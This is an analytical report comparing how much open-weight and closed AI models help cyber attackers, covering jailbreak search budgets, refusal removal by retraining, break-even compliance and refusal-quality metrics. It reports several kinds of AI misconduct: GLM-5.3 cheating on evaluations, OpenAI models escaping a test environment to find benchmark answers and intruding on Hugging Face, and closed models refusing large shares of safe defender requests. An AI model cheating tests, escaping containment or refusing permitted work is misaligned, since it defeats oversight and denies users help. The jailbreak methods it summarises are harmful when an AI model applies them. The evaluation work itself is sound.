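Suppose an attacker has the budget to test ten candidates, each drawn independently. An attacker who picks at random has a 48% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok and a 17% chance for Gemini. One who draws from the experts' candidates has a chance above 99% for both. Gemini's safeguards therefore give more protection than Grok's against an unskilled attacker with a small budget, but almost none against a skilled one.

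For a 95% chance of success on Gemini, the random searcher needs 165 candidates and the expert needs five. Software can test all 165 automatically, so the novice can match the expert's chance of success by spending more money, with hardly any more knowledge.

The experts did better mostly because they chose better techniques to combine. They concentrated on a small set of effective ones, while the random search included many that did nothing or made the jailbreak worse. A novice given a list of the effective techniques would have much of the experts' advantage. Both approaches did well against the same models in the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates on Grok and Gemini.

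The two zeros show that this kind of skill did not help against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but other kinds might. UK AISI's specialists, who were not limited to a fixed set of techniques, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards.

Which of two models is safer can also depend on the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, the original resisted better when the attacker had little computing power, but the safety-trained version did better when the attacker had more. Under an attack that uses the model's parameters, the safety-trained version was more vulnerable at every budget. Testing at only one budget, or with only one kind of access, could therefore have made either model look safer.

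A larger budget also helps with the attack itself. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to do this.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

For an open-weight model, the relevant skill is running the model and, if necessary, retraining it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a very capable attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars. The attacker can retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable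 model from scratch.

The team trained one copy to stop refusing and another to be as good as possible at cyberattacks, using 264 hacking challenges. It then tested them on harder, professional-level challenges kept out of training and on five simulated networks. It compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The team used the public version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

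The retrained cyber copy did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

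More attempts would have raised the score. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They think a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The study was a good test of the model's safety because it didn't rely on refusals that an attacker could remove. But its training set was small and its agent software basic, so a real attacker might have done better. The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven because the team did not retrain them.

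Adapting an agent can sometimes help much more. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), less than $36 of computing improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%. Refining the prompt alone could beat repeated attempts with the same prompt. Wallace and colleagues attribute their small gain partly to the extensive agent training that gpt-oss had already received, so agents with less of this training may have more room to improve.

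The August 2025 scores are now only of historical interest. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

The skill an attacker needs has probably fallen as well. Retraining a model to be better at hacking may take a specialist, but refusals have to be removed only once if whoever removes them publishes the modified model. Everyone else then needs only enough skill to run it. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public in 2025. An evaluator who assumes that each attacker must do the retraining will underestimate how many people can use the model.

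### What people achieve with AI

Models of attackers usually rest on guesses about what a novice can do. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, builds the attacker's skill into the tasks. Its benchmark splits eight attacks that a low-skilled opportunist might try into harmless-looking steps and tests whether AI models help with those steps. But splitting an attack into steps takes some skill, and only trials with people can show whether a novice would manage it.

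*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three complete attack chains to attempt and randomly assigned half the participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion could have been due to chance.

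This trial counted refusals directly. Participants had to deal with them during the attack, so the completion rates already include the time they lost. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial can't show how much better they would have done without refusals, because it had no third group with an unrestricted model.

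The results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. This setup solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. The researchers intervened only when processes stopped responding.

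The change from a chatbot to an agent matters as much as the newer models, because an agent does the work that participants in the first trial had to do themselves. But the follow-up is weaker evidence about novices, since RAND's researchers operated the agent. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

In a November 2026 trial, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). They randomly gave one person in each pair an agent, Claude Code running the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. Each proven finding earned one to eight points, depending on its severity.

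| | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The difference in how many people reached the internal network is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The agent's failure to reach it on its own is much weaker evidence, because the agent had only one run. Even with a true success rate of 65%, the same as for people with AI, it would fail a single run about a third of the time.

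Based on the logs, human judgement does seem to have contributed. The agent working alone kept attacking one web application and collected 22 findings without getting any further. When the agent got stuck on the same application, one participant moved it to another, and it then reached the internal network. Another participant stopped after accepting the agent's conclusion that no options remained. A novice might find it harder to know when to disagree, so a trial of experienced testers doesn't measure the success rate for novices. The highest score also went to someone without AI, so access to a model did not cancel out differences in skill.

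Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because it would support the work without refusing often. Their results are therefore close to what an attacker could achieve with this open-weight model, but they are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with a closed model that has strong safeguards. A trial to measure the latter would have to give participants the public version of the model, as RAND did, and count the hours they spend trying to get past its refusals.

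## How the metric changes the ranking of open and closed models

Debates about releasing model weights often come down to whether an open-weight model that rarely refuses helps attackers more than a more capable closed model that refuses most of their requests. The answer can depend on the choice of measure, as an invented pair of models shows.

### One pair of models on every measure

With its safeguards on, the closed model attempts only 5% of the hacking tasks and completes 60% of those it attempts. Each run costs $10. For $500 and ten hours of expert work, an attacker can find a jailbreak that gets every request past the safeguards. The jailbreak reduces the model's capability by 10%, so it completes 54% of all tasks. The open model attempts every task, completes 10% of them and costs $3 per run. With either model, each attempt takes an hour of the attacker's time.

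| Measure | Closed model | Open model | More useful to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60% | 10% | Closed |
| Joint success rate without a jailbreak | 3% | 10% | Open |
| Cost of a single success | $519 | $30 | Open |
| Cost per success over 100 successes | $24 | $30 | Closed |
| Hours for a single success | 11.9 | 10 | Open |
| Hours per success over 10 successes | 2.9 | 10 | Closed |
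| Novice's chance of completing one task in 20 hours | 5% | 88% | Open |
| Expert's chance of completing one task in 20 hours | over 99% | 88% | Closed |

A single success with the closed model costs $500 for the jailbreak plus $10/0.54, or $18.52, for the runs. With the open model, it costs $3/0.1, or $30. After the jailbreak, each success is therefore $11.48 cheaper with the closed model, which makes the closed model cheaper overall from the 44th success on.

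Those prices leave out wages. At $50 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,000 and each attempt costs an extra $50. A single success then costs about $1,111 with the closed model and $530 with the open one. But the closed model becomes cheaper overall from the third success instead of the 44th, because the open model needs ten attempts per success and somebody has to supervise each one.

The novice can't find a jailbreak, so the closed model helps only if the task is one of the 5% it will attempt. The expert spends ten hours on the jailbreak and has time for ten attempts, each with a 54% chance of success, compared with 20 attempts at 10% each on the open model. An expert with only 11 hours would do better with the open model, because the jailbreak would leave time for just one attempt.

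All this assumes that if the closed model refuses a request once, it will refuse it every time. If refusals were random, an attacker could resend a request until the model complied, which would take about 20 tries. If refusals were also free, a success would cost $10/0.6, or about $17, and nobody would need the jailbreak. A 5% compliance rate is much stronger protection if the model complies with one task in 20 than if it complies with one try in 20.

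If someone publishes the jailbreak, the closed model leads on every measure, including the one for novices. An attacker without any jailbreak can also use both models. If the outcomes are independent, trying each task once on the closed model and then, if that fails, once on the open model would succeed about 12.7% of the time, which is more than either model achieves alone.

### Break-even compliance

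The two models have the same joint success rate when the closed model's compliance rate multiplied by its success rate equals the open model's success rate. Solving for the compliance rate gives

break-even compliance = open model's *s* / closed model's *s*

For the invented pair, the closed model's break-even compliance rate is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%. An attacker making a single request is more likely to get a completed task from the closed model above that rate, and from the open model below it. With the jailbreak, the closed model's success rate is 54%, so the jailbreak has to get at least 18.5% of requests through (0.1/0.54) to match the open model. If the open model sometimes refuses, the numerator is multiplied by its compliance rate.

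If the open model can't do a task, break-even compliance is zero, and a closed model that can do it is the larger danger even if it complies with only one request in a thousand. If the two models are equally capable, break-even compliance is 100%, and any refusals make the closed model less useful to an attacker than the open one.

As open models improve, the closed model's safeguards therefore matter less in determining which model is the attacker's best choice. If the open model's success rate rose from 10% to 30%, break-even compliance would rise from 17% to 50%. The open model would then be the better choice even if the closed model complied with 40% of requests.

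Break-even compliance also depends on how hard the tasks are. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. The table applies this to an open model 400 points behind a closed one.

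| Task | Closed model | Open model | Break-even compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| Medium | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Very hard | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The gap in ability is the same in every row, but a closed model that complies with half of all requests would be less useful than the open model on the easy task and much more useful on the other two. Averaging over a benchmark that mixes these tasks hides the difference.

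### Measured gaps in capability

In July 2026, CAISI published scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models on two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench tests models on 41 vulnerabilities. For each one, a model can capture up to 16 "flags" by reaching milestones that range from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, and its score is the share of flags it captures. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

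| Model | ExploitBench | Break-even with GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive | Break-even with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | – | 39.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 56% | 48.4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 53% | 70.5 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 37% | 65.6 | 60% |

The closed models ran without system-level safeguards but kept their trained refusals. If they refused any tasks, their real capability is higher than the table shows and the break-even rates are lower.

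In ordinary use, Opus 4.8 probably complies less often than its break-even rate. It attempted about 24% of the higher-risk proofs of concept in CyberDualEval, less than half the rate it would need to match GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A jailbreak can reverse the order. The universal jailbreak that the UK's testers found for GPT-5.5 made it comply with every malicious cyber request they sent, far above its break-even rates of 53% and 56%. These comparisons are approximate because the compliance rates come from different tasks.

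Partial credit can change the result more than the choice of benchmark. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, with the most capable US models. Shen (2026) gives the US models' average ExploitBench score in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Break-even compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 60% |
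| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Runs that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 14–17% |
| Flaws on which the exploit could run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0% |

A US model that complied with 30% of requests would be less helpful than Kimi K3 if partial progress counts, but more helpful if only finished attacks count. An expert who can take over when the model gets stuck benefits from partial progress, but a novice usually needs the whole attack. The lower figures are also uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. After 41 failures, the true rate could still be 7%, which would put break-even compliance for running code at about 14% instead of zero.

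Irregular's tests also suggest that open-weight models have more trouble finishing long attacks than using the individual techniques. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved three small tasks requiring multi-step exploitation and low-level debugging. On the long attack workflows of CyScenarioBench, it often completed an early stage but never a whole challenge, and it solved nothing on FrontierCyber. Irregular considers it roughly as capable overall as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less reliable.

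According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in the company's tests. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on that benchmark, and closed models first solved challenges on it only in early 2026. Kimi K3 did not solve any challenges on FrontierCyber.

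*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3, part of the next round of open-weight models, and found that it carried out successful multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated instructions. An evaluator who fails to notice cheating will overestimate an open model's success rate and therefore break-even compliance.

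### What a lag in months measures

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model with similar results was released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

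AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a combined index from the research organisation Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the same lag in October. In December, AISI, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compared Moonshot's next model with Anthropic's model from June and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

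| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 runs, step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 runs, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

Faisal (2026), who gives these figures in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the lag at about four and a half months. Doing Life simulates a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The advanced version starts the attacker outside the network with no login credentials. With so few runs, the differences between the models could easily be chance, so the best estimate of break-even compliance for this pair on Doing Life is close to 100%.

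An open model can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable than the best closed model, because the lag is measured from the closed model it has caught up with. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was four months behind Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, which scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored zero on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

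A lag in capability also differs from a lag in what people can use. For the December test, AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to the public, and met no refusals. Someone with no jailbreak or special access could therefore get more help from the open model than from a closed model that performs just as well with its safeguards disabled.

### When the cheaper model costs more

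AISI's July comparison also includes prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, full run on a range | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per narrow task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, full run on a range | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per narrow task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

The prices per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they include no spending on failed attempts. AISI calculated all the figures from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other providers.

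After an attacker pays for a jailbreak, the closed model is cheaper per success only if the ratio of its success rate to the open model's is larger than the price ratio. In the invented pair, the jailbroken closed model succeeds 5.4 times as often and costs 3.3 times as much per run, so it eventually becomes cheaper. At the price ratio for GLM-5.2, the closed model would need to succeed about 2.5 times as often. At the ratio of 45 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, it could not be cheaper on any task that the open model completes more than about 2% of the time. The models may use different amounts of text on harder tasks, which would change these price ratios.

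A model with a low price per run can also have a much higher price per success, because failed runs cost money too. Faisal reports that each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42. If its failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. The true figures are probably higher, since failed runs tend to cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 on the much harder Zero Energy, where none of its runs failed. An attacker with a working jailbreak for Astra might therefore save no money by switching to the open model.

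*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. If a jailbroken closed model could do the same work for $500 per exploit, the cheaper choice would depend on the cost of the jailbreak and the number of exploits. At $14,200, FAR.AI's published lower bound for the best-defended models, an attacker would need 29 exploits before the closed model became cheaper. At $1,100, the recalculated bound, the attacker would need only three. The estimated cost of a jailbreak can therefore determine which model appears cheaper for a campaign of ordinary size.

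### Restricted access

The general public cannot use some of the most capable closed models. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it expected similar abilities to spread to other models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

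Restricted access adds another factor to the joint success rate. If *g* is the share of would-be attackers who can use the model at all, then across all of them

average success rate = *g* × *a* × *s*

A closed model's version for approved users may refuse few requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, completed 95% of one set of advanced offensive requests. Suppose a restricted version of the hypothetical closed model also complies 95% of the time, and one attacker in 100 has access to it. Its average success rate across all attackers is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.6%, compared with 10% for the open model. The restricted version would score higher than the open model only if more than 17.5% of attackers had access.

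No individual attacker succeeds at that average rate. Ninety-nine attackers get nothing from the restricted model, while the hundredth succeeds 57% of the time, almost six times as often as with the open model. If the hundredth is a foreign intelligence service using a stolen account, the average greatly understates the danger. Repeated requests and jailbreaks don't help the other 99, because they can't send the model any messages. Restricted access therefore protects best against large numbers of ordinary criminals, and its value against a few well-resourced attackers depends on how well the approved organisations protect their accounts.

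Developers of open-weight models can restrict access only until they release the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave early access only to selected security partners. Once the weights were public, *g* was 100% for anyone able to run the model, and Z.ai can no longer lower it.

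A restriction can still give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues say users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model, and Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400. These are the companies' own counts, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, a restriction gives defenders about that long to make the repairs.

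Developers can also lower an open model's capability before release by limiting what it learns, which attackers can't undo by removing its refusals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes how Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

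This reduced capability by about 10%, roughly as much as the jailbreak in the invented example. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so an attacker who found Kimi too weak could switch to another open-weight model. Attackers who can retrain Kimi might also restore some of the capability Moonshot removed.

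### Which model is the larger danger

One position is that risk depends on the most capable model that does not refuse. Fasano and colleagues argue this about GLM-5.3, saying that its weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors and that the simple attacks that bypassed them did not work on Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic benefits commercially from this conclusion, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. SaferAI's test and the threat scores in CyberDualEval also support this view for people who simply ask.

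The argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. When break-even compliance is close to 100%, as on Doing Life, even an unprotected closed model adds little to what an attacker can download. AISI calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", because developers can't withdraw downloaded copies.

The opposing position is that closed models remain the larger danger in skilled hands, or on tasks that open models can't do. Zero Energy is the clearest example. Both of the Astra models that AISI tested without safeguards got in on every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 12 times, so its true success rate is probably below 22%. If attacks on well-secured networks matter most, break-even compliance for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore between zero and about 22%. A skilled team with a working jailbreak could easily exceed that, and the best jailbreaks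 barely reduce a model's capability.

This position depends on someone getting past the safeguards. AISI's specialists have repeatedly done so with closed models, but they have advance access and the developers' cooperation. Nobody has published the most important number for this comparison, which is the compliance rate a criminal group could get from the public version of Astra over a long attack.

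The record of real attacks doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have held, benchmark scores may exaggerate the danger, or attackers may have needed more time. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use freely available tools, but not that they would have done worse with a closed model.

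The two positions are compatible if they are about different attackers and tasks. The best open model largely determines how much AI helps the many people who can't find a jailbreak, while the best closed model may matter more for a few skilled groups with difficult targets. A single ranking has to give more weight to one of these groups, but total harm could depend mainly on either, as the earlier example with novices, criminals and professional teams showed.

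A decision about releasing a model also requires comparing it with the best alternative each attacker can already use. If the invented open model is already public, releasing the closed one adds little for a novice, but it raises an expert's success rate per attempt from 10% to 54% once the expert has a jailbreak. If the closed model came first, releasing the open one raises the novice's rate from 3% to 10% and adds little for the expert.

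OpenAI's test of gpt-oss compared it with the closed model o3. The comparison was fair because o3 rarely refused. Finding that an open model only matches a closed model that refuses nearly every attack request would be much less reassuring, since most attackers can't use the abilities that the refusals block.

The same calculation applies to defenders, who also need a model that will attempt their requests. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards kept leading US models from helping. The open model was more useful for that investigation, though it was less capable. Developers of closed models can reduce these refusals by giving verified defenders a more permissive version, but until a defender is approved, refusals lower the joint success rate for defence just as they do for attack.

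## One score or several

In the comparison of two hypothetical models, one open and one closed, the closed model was more useful to an attacker on four of the eight measures, and the open model on the other four. A developer still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model.

The best argument for a single score is that somebody has to weigh the measurements against one another, and a published formula at least shows the weights. A single score also makes models easy to compare and track over time, and a company or regulator can set a threshold before anyone knows the result. Saebo and colleagues want evaluations such as CyberDualEval to serve as a "release gate" for advanced models.

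The gate they describe would allow as much defensive use of a model as possible while keeping misuse below an acceptable level. A weighted average can't enforce that limit. Suppose a score averages the share of defensive tasks a model completes and the share of attack tasks it doesn't. A model that completes 95% of the defensive tasks and 60% of the attacks scores 67.5%, while a model that completes 30% of the defensive tasks and no attacks scores 65%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, includes a proof that every weighted average has this weakness. It recommends ranking only the systems that meet the limit.

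Setting a limit on the threat score (the share of risky requests a model completes) makes the exact definition of success more important. If the limit were 25%, Claude Opus 4.8 would pass with 21.6%, but it would fail with 26.5% if the evaluator also counted requests where the model left working attack code behind before refusing.

### What one success rate hides

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues objected to single scores based on the results of varying a test's conditions. They applied eight types of jailbreak to three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a larger model, Qwen3-30B, using StrongREJECT's criteria.

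| Attack success rate | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, another jailbreak | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight jailbreaks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation attacks were the most successful of the eight according to the first two methods and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. On one model, Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 final answers contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which was no help to an attacker.

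The ranking also changed with the number of attempts. On Vicuna, a jailbreak that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five answers per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. This change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not fully explain the reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate combines how far the model complied, how severe the result was, what resources the attack took, and how much the outcome depends on the settings. They recommend reporting these separately because a single score can hide what each contributes.

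Their experiment is small, with no repeated runs and no formal check of the Qwen3 grader, and it only partly supports their recommendation. Separate reporting would make the reversal on Vicuna easier to understand by showing how many attempts each method had. But it wouldn't resolve the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, because a separate compliance rate would depend just as much on the grader, so evaluators would still need a sound definition of success.

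A score that seems to measure one thing can combine several. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed how 81 AI models responded to 398 HarmBench requests. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results, a statistical model with one dimension should predict them as well as a model with several. The best one-dimensional model assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text assigned them about 77%.

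That gap is modest, but the mix of requests matters a great deal for cyber risk. Only 67 of the 398 requests are about cybercrime, while 100 are about copyright, so a model could improve its overall score more by refusing to reproduce copyrighted text than by refusing every cybercrime request. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it can't show that one model is safer than another on a particular kind of harm.

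### When safeguards refuse defenders

A provider could get a perfect threat score of 0% by blocking every request from everyone. CyberDualEval therefore has a second measure, which also counts the safe requests that a model refuses:

refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

The correct compliance rate is the share of safe requests that the model attempts, and the correct refusal rate is the share of risky requests that it refuses. The combined score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that refuses either every request or none.

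| Model | Safe requests attempted | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The five closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

Much of this depends on what counts as safe. Saebo and colleagues count the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and these five models refused all of them. GPT-6 Astra refused only five other safe requests. With the same behaviour, Astra's refusal quality would rise to 0.99 if an evaluator classed all proofs of concept as risky, and fall to 0.49 if all were classed as safe.

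The formula also gives equal weight to a percentage point of refused defenders and a percentage point of assisted attackers. Opus 4.8 has a refusal quality of 0.554, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it attempts more requests from both defenders and attackers. Sol is preferable if helping an attacker is the worse error, and Opus 4.8 is preferable if refusing a defender is worse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports the two error rates separately, so readers can choose their own weights.

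CyberDualEval measures the quality of a model's help separately from its refusal quality. This measure, safe utility, is the share of automatically checkable safe requests that the model completes correctly. The three open-weight models score between 61.9% and 68.2%. Opus 5.5 scores about 61%, which probably overstates how much it would help a defender, because it attempted only about one in seven of the analysis requests that had no automatic check.

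### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, such refusals hindered an investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents had broken into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The investigators then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and any exposed credentials inside the company. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually take days.

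Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to a benchmark.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story. Its business is built around open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). But the company also wrote in its disclosure that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

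One incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, but this one reveals a gap in the benchmarks. A test that treats all requests containing attack code as risky would count these refusals as successes for the safeguards. CyberDualEval's refusal quality metric would also miss them, because none of its three phases involves investigating an attack that has already happened.

### Weighting by severity

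Success rates usually count every completed task equally, although a few attacks cause a disproportionate share of the harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to tell severe requests from minor ones, designed to help developers decide what a model should refuse. Experts rate the technical content of each request on five dimensions and ignore the user's stated purpose.

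| Dimension | What the experts estimate | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none; near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The likely harm if the user is malicious | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Non-expert; expert |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
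| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often legitimate users ask for this | Extremely rare; extremely common |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates the harm a successful attack would cause. An evaluator could turn these ratings into a weight for each request, but would have to choose the numbers, since the framework uses only categories.

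The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 80 minor requests and 20 severe ones. Model A completes 40 of the minor requests and none of the severe ones. Model B completes 10 minor and 15 severe. Without weights, A looks more dangerous, with a success rate of 40% compared with 25%. If a severe success counts as much as ten minor ones, A scores 14% and B 57%. The two models tie when a severe success counts twice as much as a minor one, and B ranks as more dangerous at any higher weight.

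Publishing this break-even weight would be more useful than picking one weight, because experts often disagree about severity. Linder and colleagues' experts couldn't agree on whether one task required an apprentice's skills or a practitioner's. The framework also allows different policies. One of its sample policies permits eight of nine example combinations of ratings, and another permits only five.

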